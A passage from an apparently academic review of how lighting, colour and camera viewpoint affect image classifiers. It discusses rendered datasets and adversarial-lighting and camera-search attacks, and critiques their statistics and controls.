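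The corrected figure would still describe only one scene. A red light might reduce accuracy less on an open plain than among the furnishings of an opera house. PUG: ImageNet also never rotates an object under coloured light, so it has no data on how light colour and pose interact. PUG: Animals, a companion dataset by the same team, crosses 70 animals with 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles, but does not vary the lighting.

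Changing the background also changes the lighting, as the names of two of the 64 scenes, "TokyoDay" and "TokyoNight", suggest. The background column therefore combines the effects of surroundings and lighting, so a low score there does not prove that a model depends on context.

### Turning the object or moving the camera

PUG: ImageNet offers one comparison that bears on light and pose, because Bordes and colleagues turned both the object and the camera through the same six yaw angles. The camera presumably travels around the object, which would leave the frame if the camera swivelled by 180° on the spot. Of the two rotations, only the object's changes the shading of a matt surface.

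ResNet-50 scored 38.1% when the camera moved and 38.0% when the object turned, and the two scores differ by less than 2 points for every model. The new shading on a turned object seems to have lowered scores little beyond the effect of the new view. However, the shading may have changed little if the light came from straight above, as in *Strike (with) a Pose*.

All 12 models did worse when the object rolled than when the camera did, by 4 points for ResNet-50, 8 for Swin and 9 for CLIP ViT-L/14. Shading could explain this, because rolling an object moves its surfaces relative to the lamp. But the two sets of pictures also differ in their backgrounds, which tilt with the object when the camera rolls and stay upright when only the object rolls.

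The team also found no significant correlation between a model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs and its accuracy on any of the factors. This is only weak evidence that the two are independent. For light, the correlation is 0.53 with a p-value of 0.14, which implies a sample of about nine models. In a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Better classifiers may well handle odd lighting better, but nine models are too few to tell.

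### Four colours in the same scenes

Gutbier (2025), in *Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin*, a student thesis from the University of Bamberg, compared light colours in a way that PUG: ImageNet did not. Gutbier's dataset has 86,016 pictures, one for every combination of eight scenes, 28 objects, six surface materials, four light colours, eight camera positions and the presence or absence of fog. Every colour appears equally often with every scene and every camera position, so neither can explain a difference between the colours.

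ConvNeXt-Large was the best of the eight networks. It is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters, and its design borrows from transformers. It correctly classified 40% of the pictures in white light, 38% in green, 37% in red and 35% in blue. Swin-B did slightly better in red light (30%) than in white (29%). Moving the camera affected ConvNeXt-Large much more than changing the colour of the light, as its accuracy was 61% from the front and 27% from the right-hand side.

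A drop of 2 to 5 points is much smaller than the low light scores in PUG: ImageNet would suggest. This fits the suspicion that Opera caused much of the drop there, but three features of the thesis probably make its estimate too low. Gutbier left out objects, such as oranges, that became unrecognisable after changes of material or lighting, and colour matters most for those objects. Five of the six materials had already replaced the object's natural surface, for example with plain white or a checkerboard, so there was less familiar colour for the coloured light to change. And if the scenes kept some of their own light, the coloured lamp would not have reduced any colour channel to zero.

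The number of pictures also makes the result look more certain than it is. Each colour has 21,504 pictures, but they show the same 28 objects from seven categories. The experiment measures the effect on those objects precisely, but it is much weaker evidence about objects in general.

The 40% and 35% figures are averages over all camera positions, so they show the main effect of colour. Measuring the interaction between colour and viewpoint requires the accuracy for each of the 32 combinations of colour and camera position, each of which has 2,688 pictures. Light and material should also interact, because under the matt formula a neon-green coating turns nearly black under a red lamp, while a white one turns bright red.

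### Twenty-seven lightings in one kitchen

*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) uses a larger crossed design. Its Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset (NVD) has about 272,000 pictures of 92 household objects on a table in a rendered kitchen. The light comes from 27 panoramas, each recording how much light arrives from every direction. They range from very dark to overexposed, and some have coloured sunlight or moonlight. The kitchen stays the same under all of them, which avoids the main problem with PUG: ImageNet.

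The team made five series of pictures under each lighting. They turned the object in steps of 15°, moved the camera around it in steps of 30°, raised the camera from table height to directly overhead, shrank the object to a fifth of its size, and slid another object in front of it.

Ruiz and colleagues wanted to compare networks that differ in how well they cope with computer graphics in the first place. Plain accuracy would mix that difference with robustness. They therefore chose an easy reference condition for each series and measured the share of correct predictions that survive a change:

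conserved share = (scenes right both at the reference and after the change) / (scenes right at the reference).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an experimenter shows two networks 200 scenes, each with one object under one lighting, and then turns every object to face backwards.

| | Right at the reference | Of these, still right after the turn | Newly right after the turn | Accuracy before and after | Conserved share |
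|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 160 | 96 | 10 | 80% → 53% | 60% |
| Network B | 100 | 70 | 4 | 50% → 37% | 70% |

Network B has the higher conserved share, although network A is right more often both before and after the turn. The measure is partly meant to allow this, since it ignores scenes that a network got wrong before the turn. But it also favours weak networks. The 100 scenes that B gets right at the reference are probably the easier ones, and networks are more likely to stay right on easy scenes after a turn. Restricting the calculation to scenes that both networks get right at the reference would remove most of this advantage.

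In the published results, a prediction counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five. Ruiz and colleagues chose this criterion because the table under the objects is also an ImageNet category, and a network whose top label is "dining table" may still have recognised the mug on it.

### ConvNeXt against Swin

The networks were five sizes or versions of ConvNeXt, each paired with a Swin of nearly the same size and ImageNet accuracy. "22k" marks networks first trained on a larger ImageNet collection with about 22,000 categories. The NVD columns give top-five accuracy over the whole dataset.

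| Pair | ConvNeXt, ImageNet (top label) | Swin, ImageNet (top label) | ConvNeXt, NVD | Swin, NVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 82.1% | 81.2% | 46.7% | 41.1% |
| Small | 83.1% | 83.2% | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| Base | 83.8% | 83.5% | 50.2% | 45.2% |
| Base, 22k | 85.8% | 85.2% | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Large, 22k | 86.6% | 86.3% | 67.6% | 61.4% |

ConvNeXt and Swin networks that score equally on photographs differ by 2 to 7 points on the rendered scenes, always in favour of ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt also kept more of its correct predictions on average when the object turned, when the camera moved around it, and when the camera looked down from above. It usually did better on small objects too, but Swin did better when another object hid most of the target. Larger networks and the larger training collection helped both designs. Even so, the best network, ConvNeXt-Large, kept only about 73% of its correct predictions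 when the camera moved from 45° above the horizontal to directly overhead.

The networks' unfamiliarity with computer graphics doesn't explain their failures on turned objects. In the supplement, Ruiz and colleagues trained the networks further on the same rendered objects, in the reference pose under bright light, then tested them with the objects turned. The results were much the same as before the extra training, except that the performance of some of the smaller ConvNeXts collapsed when the object faced backwards.

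All these curves average over the 27 lightings. The supplement shows one object under each lighting but gives no accuracy per lighting, so the lights only add variety to an experiment about pose, size and occlusion.

Ruiz and colleagues draw one conclusion about light, from two of the series. ConvNeXt's lead over Swin was larger when the camera moved around the object than when the object turned in front of a fixed camera, and they suggest that this is because ConvNeXt is also more robust to lighting. Many of the panoramas have a bright window behind the object, so the moving camera captures either a sunlit object or a dark one against the glare. When the object turns instead, the lamp stays in the same place relative to the camera, and they describe the lighting as fixed.

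The lighting is fixed only relative to the camera, so turning the object still changes its shading, and neither series isolates pose from light. The camera series also changes which part of the kitchen is behind the object, and Swin might be worse at ignoring the background. The larger gap is therefore weak evidence about lighting.

### Finding the interaction in the kitchen pictures

The same pictures allow a direct test, which would start by keeping the object in its reference pose and varying only the lighting. The reference would be a bright, even lighting, and the conserved share under each of the other 26 would measure how much harm that lighting does. Because the panoramas differ in brightness, direction and colour together, this step could identify harmful lightings but not the property that causes the harm.

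The second step is to measure the interaction between brightness and pose. The series with the turning object shows each of 92 objects in 24 poses under each of 27 lights, for a total of 59,616 pictures. A researcher could sort the lights by the average brightness of the kitchen, take the nine brightest and the nine dimmest, and compare five poses near the front with five near the back. Each object then has 45 pictures for each of the four combinations of brightness and pose, enough to compute an interaction for each object. The average of these is the interaction for the whole set.

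The standard error must be calculated from the spread between objects, because the 180 pictures of one pillow are far from independent. If the interaction varies between objects with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average has a standard error of 30/√92, or about 3 points. An average interaction of −10 points would therefore be clearly distinguishable from zero.

The 92 models are spread unevenly across 17 categories, with 15 pillows, ten computer mice and nine dumbbells but only one microwave. A pillow looks much the same from the front and the back, so the pillows could hide an interaction that affects the other objects. Averaging within each category first would prevent this.

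### Panoramas that change the background too

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) also used panoramas as light sources, but kept them visible behind the object. 3DB is a program for finding a vision model's weaknesses. The user chooses which properties of a scene to vary, and the program renders the combinations, runs the model on them and sorts the failures. The team used it on ResNet-18, a small network that classifies 69.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

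Across 20 panoramas, the network's average accuracy on objects in random positions differed greatly, and was five times as high in a factory yard as on a grey pier. Leclerc and colleagues then rendered a coffee mug in 408 panoramas. The network recognised it best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, even though mugs are more often found indoors. The researchers attribute this to clutter, and accuracy did fall as the number of background edges rose.

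Light is a second possible explanation. An open sky lights a mug from many directions, while a room may light it from a single window. The number of edges in a panorama is probably related to the kind of light it casts, so the correlation with edges can't rule light out. A renderer can take the light from one panorama and the visible background from another. Pairing every light with every background from the 20 panoramas, 400 combinations in all, would separate their effects.

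3DB also found an interaction that testing one factor at a time would have missed. The network was generally very accurate on an orange enlarged to twice its size, but it failed on the same enlarged orange in one brightly lit mountain landscape, photographed in the late afternoon. That panorama supplied both the scenery and the sunlight, so the orange's size might be interacting with either.

### Rebuilding rendered failures in a real room

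A failure in a rendered scene is only useful if it also happens with a real object. To test whether this was the case, Leclerc and colleagues furnished a studio room and built an accurate 3D model of it. They used real objects for which they had 3D models, some from a public collection and some they scanned themselves. They used 3DB to vary each object's position and orientation in the virtual room. For each object, they then picked five renders that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified.

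They then rebuilt these scenes in the real room, ten for each object. A phone app overlaid the render on the live camera view so that the person could move the object until the two lined up. In 85% of cases, ResNet-18 was either right on both the photograph and the render or wrong on both.

Half of the chosen renders were failures, so the renders and photographs would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance. They agreed 85% of the time, which is good evidence that the object's pose and position cause most of the failures and rendering flaws cause few. Imperfect alignment may explain some of the remaining 15%.

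The match was worse for metal objects, such as a hammer and a drill, than for a bowl, a mug or a sandal. Metal partly reflects its surroundings, so its appearance depends on the whole room. Scanning also tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour, so a recorded highlight stays in place when the lamp moves. The team adjusted the materials by hand to reduce such errors.

These errors would matter more in a test of lighting than they did here. Leclerc and colleagues matched the virtual room's lighting to the studio's and did not vary it, so the 85% applies only to failures caused by pose and position. It does not establish that a network that misclassifies a render in red light would also fail under a real red lamp. The same procedure could test that with coloured bulbs in the studio. For each object and colour, it would use five renders that the network classifies correctly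 and five that it misclassifies.

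## Computing a light that fools a classifier

The rendered test sets in the previous section used fixed lists of lights, such as seven colours or 27 panoramas. Liu and colleagues instead computed a new light for each picture. They kept the object and camera still and used the classifier's gradients to work out what change in lighting would cause an error.

### Describing light with 147 numbers

Light can reach an object from every direction, but a search can adjust only a finite list of numbers. Liu and colleagues therefore described the light as a weighted sum of spherical harmonics, a fixed set of patterns on the sphere of directions. With the right weights, enough of these patterns reproduce any pattern of light, and the first few capture its broad shape.

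The patterns come in bands. Band 0 has a single pattern, equal light from everywhere. Band 1 has three, each of which brightens one side and darkens the opposite side (left and right, up and down, front and back). Band l has 2l + 1 patterns, which alternate more finely as l grows. The light from direction ω is

u(ω) = Σ Uₗₘ Yₗₘ(ω),

where Yₗₘ is a pattern and the coefficient Uₗₘ is the amount of it. Bands 0 to 6 have 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 + 11 + 13 = 49 coefficients. Red, green and blue each have their own set, which makes 49 × 3 = 147 numbers.

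Stopping at band 6 keeps the light smooth. The finest patterns take about 30° to go from bright to dark, so the search can't produce a pinpoint spotlight or a narrow stripe. Most everyday lighting is smooth in this sense. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that bands 0 to 2, with nine numbers per colour, reproduce the shading of matt objects to within about 1%.

A matt surface smooths the light further, because each point collects light from a whole hemisphere. If pixel j shows a point with reflectance ρⱼ and surface normal nⱼ, its value is

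Iⱼ = ρⱼ Σ wₗ Uₗₘ Yₗₘ(nⱼ).

The weights wₗ are 3.14, 2.09 and 0.79 for bands 0 to 2, −0.13 for band 4 and 0.05 for band 6. For bands 3 and 5 they are exactly zero, so 18 of the 49 coefficients in each colour have no effect on the picture. Only 93 of the 147 numbers in the search therefore affect the picture, and the 27 in bands 0 to 2 have most of the influence.

Smooth light can still be very unusual. Because each colour has separate coefficients, the light can be deep red from one side and blue from the other. The update rule also doesn't prevent the sum from falling below zero in some directions, which no lamp can reproduce.

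### From the classifier's loss to the light

The search minimises a cost, which in its simplest form is

C = log p(correct label) − log p(chosen wrong label).

The second term is optional. Without it, the search accepts any error.

To lower C, the program needs to know how it responds to each coefficient. Light affects the cost only through the pixels, so the chain rule splits the answer into two factors:

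∂C/∂Uₗₘ = Σⱼ (∂C/∂Iⱼ) × (∂Iⱼ/∂Uₗₘ).

The first factor is the cost's response to pixel j, which comes from differentiating through the network, as in an ordinary pixel attack. The second is the pixel's response to the light, and supplying it is the job of the differentiable renderer. For a matt object it follows directly from the formula for Iⱼ:

∂Iⱼ/∂Uₗₘ = ρⱼ wₗ Yₗₘ(nⱼ).

This is the value pixel j would have if one unit of that pattern were the only light in the scene. The program then moves every coefficient a small step γ downhill:

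Uₗₘ ← Uₗₘ − γ ∂C/∂Uₗₘ.

In a simplified example, two pixels have reflectance 0.5, one on a surface facing left and one on a surface facing right. The cost changes by −2 per unit of extra brightness in the left pixel and by +2 in the right one. Adding one unit of even light brightens both pixels by 0.5, and the effects on the cost, −1 and +1, cancel. Adding one unit of the left-right pattern brightens the left pixel by 0.5 and darkens the right one by 0.5, which changes the cost by −1 − 1 = −2. With γ = 0.1, the step raises the left-right coefficient by 0.2 and leaves the even-light coefficient unchanged. A pixel attack could change the two pixels independently, but this method can change them only in ways that some light would produce.

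The finite differences used in *Strike (with) a Pose* would need 294 renders per step for 147 coefficients. The analytic formula gives all the derivatives at once, and Liu and colleagues usually found a light that caused a misclassification in fewer than ten steps, which took a few seconds.

That speed depends on three simplifications. All surfaces are matt, so there are no highlights. All lights are distant, so a point's brightness depends on the direction it faces, not its position. Light reflects off only one surface before reaching the camera, and the renderer ignores anything that would block it, so objects cast no shadows. A real lamp would add all of these effects, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether their computed lights still cause errors when reproduced physically.

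### Lights that carry over to other networks

The target was a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet. The team collected 75 textured 3D shapes, kept only views and backgrounds that the network classified correctly, and started each search from a measured real-world light. Under one computed light, the network labeled a T-shirt a "miniskirt", but with only 28% confidence, against 21% for "t-shirt". Under another, it labeled a street sign a "water tower" with 48% confidence.

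Liu and colleagues also attacked the objects' geometry, by moving points on the surface slightly. They then ran four other networks on 5,000 of the pictures that had fooled the ResNet:

| Network tested | Errors with altered lighting | Errors with altered geometry |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.2% | 70.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 78.6% | 71.1% |
| VGG | 65.0% | 58.9% |
| DenseNet | 43.5% | 40.1% |

These rates probably overstate how well the lights transfer. The team selected starting pictures that the ResNet classified correctly, but AlexNet may have gotten some of them wrong even under the original light. AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the least accurate of the four on ImageNet, have the highest rates, and DenseNet, the most accurate, has the lowest. That is the order to expect if some of the failures had nothing to do with the new light. Running each network on the same pictures under the original light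 would show how many of them it already got wrong.

Computed lights caused more errors than random ones when the team capped the change in each coefficient at 0.1. This comparison is fair because both kinds of light had the same limit. The cap doesn't make light comparable with geometry, where the limit was a displacement of 0.002 along each axis.

### One light, many views

A light that causes an error from one camera position might be harmless from another. To test this, Liu and colleagues sampled 500 correctly classified views of a shape, computed a light using only a few of them, and counted the errors over the whole set. To use several views, the program adds their gradients before each step.

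| Views used in the search | Errors with altered light | Errors with altered shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 64.2% | 3.6% |

Only the camera moved between views, so the shading on the matt surface stayed the same and did not confound the effect of viewpoint. A light that fooled the classifier from one position did so from fewer than a third of all positions, so how much a light harms the classifier depends on the viewpoint, at least for lights computed this way. But a search over just five views found a light that caused errors from most of the others, so the harm is not limited to a few special combinations of light and viewpoint.

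The test can't show how large the interaction is in general. The team chose only views that the classifier got right under the original light, and some of these were probably closer to being misclassified than others. The table also doesn't break down the results by object.

The altered shapes may have done so badly because a dent is visible only from some sides, while a new light reaches surfaces all around the object. Larger deformations might have carried over better.

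Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, got a similar result with real objects. They projected a faint pattern onto an object and photographed it from 20 camera positions that the search had not used. They fitted a renderer to photographs of each scene to model how the projected light reflects off the surface, and the search averaged the loss over several views. The classifiers were wrong in 50.7% of tests when the search used one view, 68.5% when it used five, and 90.9% when it used 18. The targets included a vision transformer and ConvNeXt V2, so the weakness isn't limited to the networks of 2018.

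This experiment used only three scenes, and its error count includes any photograph that the classifier would also have got wrong under plain grey light. A projected pattern can contain fine detail, which smooth light from a distance cannot, so it acts more like temporary paint than a new lamp. It fails if the object moves, and it works less well on dark surfaces, which absorb much of the projected light.

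### Restricting the light to a sky

Few of the lights that 147 coefficients can describe ever occur outdoors. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a standard model of daylight that has three parameters: the height of the sun, its compass direction and the haziness of the air. The model turns these three numbers into the spherical-harmonic coefficients, so the chain rule gains one more factor. For the haziness τ it becomes

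∂C/∂τ = Σ (∂C/∂Uₗₘ) × (∂Uₗₘ/∂τ).

The search still found skies that caused errors, but with more difficulty. The team attributes this to the small number of parameters and reports no success rate. The result suggests that some errors in the main experiment depended on light that the sky never produces, such as strongly coloured light.

With only three parameters, a grid search can replace a gradient search. Ten sun heights, 36 sun directions and ten haze levels make 3,600 renders of each object. Testing them all would find the worst sky on the grid and measure what share of those skies cause an error, which an attack rate does not show.

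### Five hundred photographs of oranges

Liu and colleagues then used renders made under computed lights as training data and tested the trained network on real photographs. They trained a small network, a 16-layer WideResNet, on CIFAR-100, which has 32 × 32-pixel pictures in 100 categories. In one version they added 100 renders of oranges under adversarial light, and updated the lights in every round of training to target the network's current weaknesses. In another they added 100 renders of oranges under random light.

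The test used 500 pictures of oranges, taken in a laboratory while a projector cast different lighting patterns on the fruit. The figures are averages over five trained networks.

| Training data | Accuracy on the orange photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| With 100 randomly lit renders | 40.4% |
| With 100 adversarially lit renders | 65.8% |

The added renders made up only about 0.2% of the training pictures, and accuracy on CIFAR-100's own test set stayed at about 77% in all three cases. The random-light control shows that extra pictures of oranges produced more than half of the gain. The other 25 points came from replacing random lights with adversarial ones. But the two sets of lights may also have differed in strength, since the random ones changed each coefficient by up to 0.5, while the adversarial search took up to 30 steps of 0.05.

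The paper also lacks a control using 100 renders of oranges under ordinary light. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the first 36-point gain came from varied lighting and how much from a cleaner view of an orange on a plain background. The 4.6% is hard to interpret too, because the paper doesn't report accuracy for the same oranges under plain white light. The original network may have failed because of the laboratory setting as much as the coloured patterns.

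The most serious problem is that every test photograph shows an orange. A network that labeled any round object under strange light "orange" would score 100%. All the added renders had that label, so training may have encouraged this error, and the team does not report how often the network mislabels other objects as oranges. The steady 77% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is little reassurance, because apples make up only 1% of that test set and mislabeling half of them as oranges would lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Photographs of apples, peppers and balls under the same projected patterns would show whether the network makes this mistake.

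The experiment is good evidence that rendered lighting can improve a network's performance on real photographs of one kind of object, but much weaker evidence that the network learned to discount lighting in general.

### Searches that found light less harmful

Two other teams ran gradient searches over light and had less success. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, attacked networks fine-tuned on renders of 55 object categories. They kept the camera fixed and limited the change in each pixel to 18 of 255 brightness levels, whichever scene property the search altered.

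| What the search could change | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels directly | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Light | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |

Zeng and colleagues applied the same pixel limit to light, shape and material because these have different units and no common scale. But the limit is harsh for light, because a new lamp changes large parts of the picture at once and soon reaches it. A search over surface normals can tilt the surface at each pixel separately, almost as freely as a pixel attack. The gap between light and normals therefore reflects the freedom of each search more than the classifier's tolerance. In one example from *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, the largest pixel change was 82% of the full range, compared with 7% in Zeng and colleagues' work.

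The other team found that changing the lighting did not affect their classifier's accuracy, so they left it out of their tables. In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) retrained the last layer of a VGG-16 on renders of 12 categories, on which it was 98.6% accurate. Three gradient methods that moved only the camera reduced accuracy to between 54.3% and 74.1%.

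The search was too weak to show that viewpoint matters more than light. It took only five steps, and the paper gives step sizes for the camera and the shape but none for the light. Gradients were not very effective even for viewpoint. The best gradient attack, which changed both the camera angle and the shape, left accuracy at 48.5%, while trying five evenly spaced camera angles within about 43° and keeping the most harmful reduced it to 27.4%. The gradient search could have missed harmful lights too.

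### What later renderers changed

Hull and colleagues' survey counted two attacks on illumination, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Zeng and colleagues, and called for work on shadows, coloured light and lamps of different shapes. Such work is difficult partly because the tools are limited. According to *UNDREAM* (2025), differentiable renderers lack complex weather and other simulation features, so researchers who study attacks often prefer game engines and driving simulators, which supply no gradients. Searches over light can also use methods that need no gradients, such as evolutionary ones, or relight existing photographs.

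Newer attacks with differentiable renderers model light more accurately, but they mostly alter something other than the light. *Tex3D* (2026) and *UniTexture* (2026) compute surface patterns that mislead robot control models. *Tex3D* copies the simulator's lighting into the differentiable renderer at every step. *UniTexture* fits the lamp's position and colour to the simulator's images and then keeps them fixed, because an attack computed under the wrong light might exploit errors in the rendering.

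*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) computes camouflage that hides a car from object detectors. The camouflage is the attack, and it has to work despite changes in the light. The renderer stores the car's colour, roughness and metallic sheen separately from the illumination, so the program can relight the car as it develops the pattern. The program searches for the camera positions and lights under which the camouflage works worst, then improves the pattern for those conditions.

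Excluding bounced light is no longer necessary. In *Scene Parameter Saliency via Differentiable Light Transport*, Beresna and Fiume (2026) followed light through up to six bounces in a rendered dining room and computed how ResNet-50's score for "folding chair" responded to each material in the scene. Reflections in a chrome wall affected the score, an effect the 2018 renderer could not have represented. Beresna and Fiume used the gradients to explain the score, not to attack the network. Computing the same gradients with respect to the lamps would allow a search like Liu and colleagues' in a room with mirrors and indirect light.

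## Searching camera and light separately in the same scenes

Jain and colleagues attacked one classifier through both the camera and the lighting, but their search over light was too weak to support a comparison. In *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting*, Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2021) ran one search method twice in the same rendered scenes, changing only the camera in one run and only the lamps in the other. For every network, the camera search found errors more often. This is the most direct evidence so far that viewpoint is a greater weakness than light, but the result depends on the range each search was allowed, and there is no obvious way to match a change in the lamps to a change in the camera.

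### Scenes drawn from known distributions

The team took 40 objects in each of 11 categories, such as chairs, guitars and knives, from ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D models. They rendered each object 1,000 times, which makes 440,000 pictures, or about half a million as the paper rounds it. Every scene has one object, one camera, one to four lamps and a constant background. The program drew these settings at random:

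| Part of the scene | Setting | Numbers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Position | 3 | any direction, 0.5 to 8 units away |
| Camera | Point it aims at | 3 | near the object |
| Camera | Up direction | 3 | any |
| Camera | Field of view | 1 | 35° to 100° |
| Each lamp | Position | 3 | any direction, 1 to 8 units away |
| Each lamp | Point it aims at | 3 | near the object |
| Each lamp | Height and width | 2 | 0.1 to 5 units |
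| Each lamp | Red, green and blue intensity | 3 | 0 to 1 |

A scene with n lamps therefore has 10 + 11n settings, from 21 with one lamp to 54 with four. The team also replaced every object's surface with the same plain, nearly matt white material, so a network couldn't learn to recognise guitars by their wood grain.

The object stays still in both searches, which separates view from shading much better than a turntable does.

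Unlike in most of the experiments described so far, Madan and colleagues trained their networks on the renders themselves and tested them on new scenes drawn from the same distributions, which cover all directions and colours evenly. They call errors in such scenes "in-distribution". A network trained on photographs, by contrast, may fail under a red lamp or from below simply because it has rarely seen such pictures. Only one network, a ResNet-18, was pretrained, so the results mostly show how well networks can learn to handle light and viewpoint, rather than how existing classifiers perform.

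### How CMA-ES finds a harmful setting

The team first tried gradient descent, as in the lighting attacks of the previous section, but it struggled to find errors. They blame the small number of settings. They switched to CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needs only the classifier's output for each picture, and named their attack CMA-Search. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains the algorithm in full. In simplified form, each round has five steps:

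1. Draw λ candidate settings from a bell-shaped cloud, the normal distribution N(m, σ²C). The mean m starts at the settings of a correctly classified picture, the covariance matrix C gives the cloud its shape, and the step size σ gives it its width.
2. Render and classify every candidate, and stop if any label is wrong.
3. Rank the candidates by the probability of the correct label, lowest first, and keep the top few.
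4. Shift the mean to a weighted average of the kept candidates, m′ = Σ wᵢxᵢ. The weights add up to 1 and favour the best candidates.
5. Reshape the cloud with C′ = (1 − c)C + c Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ, where yᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/σ is the step that led to candidate i and c is a learning rate.

Here is one round with two settings, four candidates and invented probabilities:

| Change in yaw | Change in elevation | Probability of the correct label | Kept |
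|---|---|---|---|
| +4° | +1° | 70% | yes |
| +2° | −3° | 80% | yes |
| −3° | +2° | 95% | no |
| −5° | −1° | 97% | no |

With equal weights, the mean moves to +3° of yaw and −1° of elevation. The squares of the kept steps average 10 for yaw and 5 for elevation, so a cloud that began round becomes wider in yaw, and the next candidates vary more in that direction. The full algorithm also increases σ when successive shifts of the mean point the same way and reduces it when they cancel out.

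Hansen notes that the algorithm depends only on the ranking of the candidates. A fall in probability from 99.99% to 99.98% can therefore guide the algorithm as effectively as a fall from 90% to 50%, which helps when a classifier's confidence is close to 100%.

CMA-Search stops an unsuccessful search after 15 rounds. The algorithm's default for ten settings is ten candidates per round, which would make 150 renders, compared with 5,000 in ViewFool.

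### The attack rates

The anti-aliased network blurs its internal feature maps before shrinking them, so that a small shift of the image affects its output less. The "truly shift-invariant" network samples its feature maps in a way that guarantees the same output after a shift. DeiT is a vision transformer designed to learn from less data, and its distilled version also learns from another network's outputs.

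*In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) extended the work and revised the light figures. The attack rates and distances below are the revised ones, and the accuracies on random scenes come from the 2021 work. "Distance" is the average change in the settings when a search succeeded, as a percentage of their range.

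| Network | Accuracy on random scenes | Camera attack rate | Light attack rate | Camera distance | Light distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% | 1.83% | 6.52% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% | 1.79% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased | 82% | 45% | 40% | 2.32% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant | 80% | 53% | 25% | 2.22% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% | 1.34% | 4.63% |
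| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% | 1.27% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% | 1.22% | 4.49% |

Each rate is the average of ten runs, each starting from 20 correctly classified pictures. If those are 200 different pictures, the standard error of each rate is about 3 points. The gap between camera and light is then much too large to be chance for six of the networks, at 20 to 34 points. For the anti-aliased network, the gap is only 5 points, about one standard error of the difference.

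The gap was much larger in 2021, at 25 points, when the light attack rate for the anti-aliased network was 20%. Between the two versions, the light rates of all seven networks rose by 1 to 20 points, while the camera rates stayed the same. Presumably the light rates rose because the light search improved, not because the networks changed.

The 2021 version also includes a test of two-dimensional image shifts. The truly shift-invariant network was wrong in only 4% of cases in that test, but a small camera movement could fool it in 53%. Moving a camera changes the perspective and which parts of the object are hidden, and a design that handles two-dimensional shifts doesn't address those changes.

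The camera movements could be very small. Madan and colleagues printed the camera's coordinates for four examples, and these imply that the camera moved around the object by about 12°, 1°, 2° and 3°. In one of the published pairs, the label changed from "knife" to "guitar".

The accuracy column makes these results less surprising. ResNet-18 misclassifies one random scene in four, so the chance of at least one error among ten unrelated scenes would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. CMA-Search made up to 150 tries near each correctly classified picture and found an error in only 71% of cases, so scenes near a correctly classified one are safer than the average scene. The transformers have both the lowest accuracy and the highest attack rates, probably because half a million pictures is a small training set for a transformer without pretraining. Their results are weak evidence about the transformers in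 everyday use.

### Is viewpoint the greater weakness?

The camera search succeeded more often and moved its settings by a smaller percentage of their range. The smaller percentage doesn't establish that networks tolerate new light better than new views, because it doesn't measure how different the pictures look. If the camera's range is 16 units wide (8 on either side of the object), 1.83% of it is about 0.29 units. Moving sideways by that distance changes the viewing angle by about 17° when the camera is 1 unit from the object, but by only 2° when it is 8 units away. The percentage also depends on the range the experimenter chose. If the team had allowed lamps twice as far away, the same lamp movement would have counted as roughly half the change.

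The distances are also loosely defined. The 2021 abstract reports lighting changes of under 11.6%, but the main text gives under 5% for the lamp's position and uses 11.6% for the point the camera aims at. Each search stops at the first error, which may not be the nearest, and failed searches have no distance.

The initial spread of candidates may explain part of the difference between 1.83% and 6.52%. In the printed algorithm, C starts as the identity matrix, which gives every setting the same spread in its own units. Hansen recommends matching each variable's initial spread to its range. The colour intensities have a range of 1, the camera's coordinates a range of about 16 and the field of view a range of 65. With a spread of 0.1, the first candidates would typically differ by 10% of the colour range but only 0.6% of the camera's position range. Unless the team's code rescaled the settings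 first, the light search started with larger steps relative to the range of its settings than the camera search did.

The two searches also differ in dimension. The camera has 10 settings, while the lamps have between 11 and 44 if the search changes all of them. For n settings, the symmetric matrix C has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, so the search must learn 55 for the camera and 990 for four lamps. Extra settings offer more ways to cause an error, but the search has only 15 rounds to find them. Moving one lamp of four changes only part of the light.

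Removing the texture probably affected both searches. Without colour or pattern, a network can use only outline and shading. Moving the camera changes the outline, so networks may depend more on viewpoint here than they would with textured objects. Shading also matters more than usual, which should help the light search. Coloured light can do little to mislead a network, because the objects had no familiar colours for it to change.

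Madan and colleagues also rescaled every picture to zero mean and unit standard deviation before classifying it. If the background is black, this cancels any change that brightens or dims all the lamps equally, so the light search could gain nothing from such changes. No camera change is similarly useless to a search, except perhaps a slight zoom.

In scenes with white objects and several lamps, a short search over the camera found errors more often than a short search over the light. The same could well be true under other conditions, but these attack rates don't establish it.

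### What a fair scale could be

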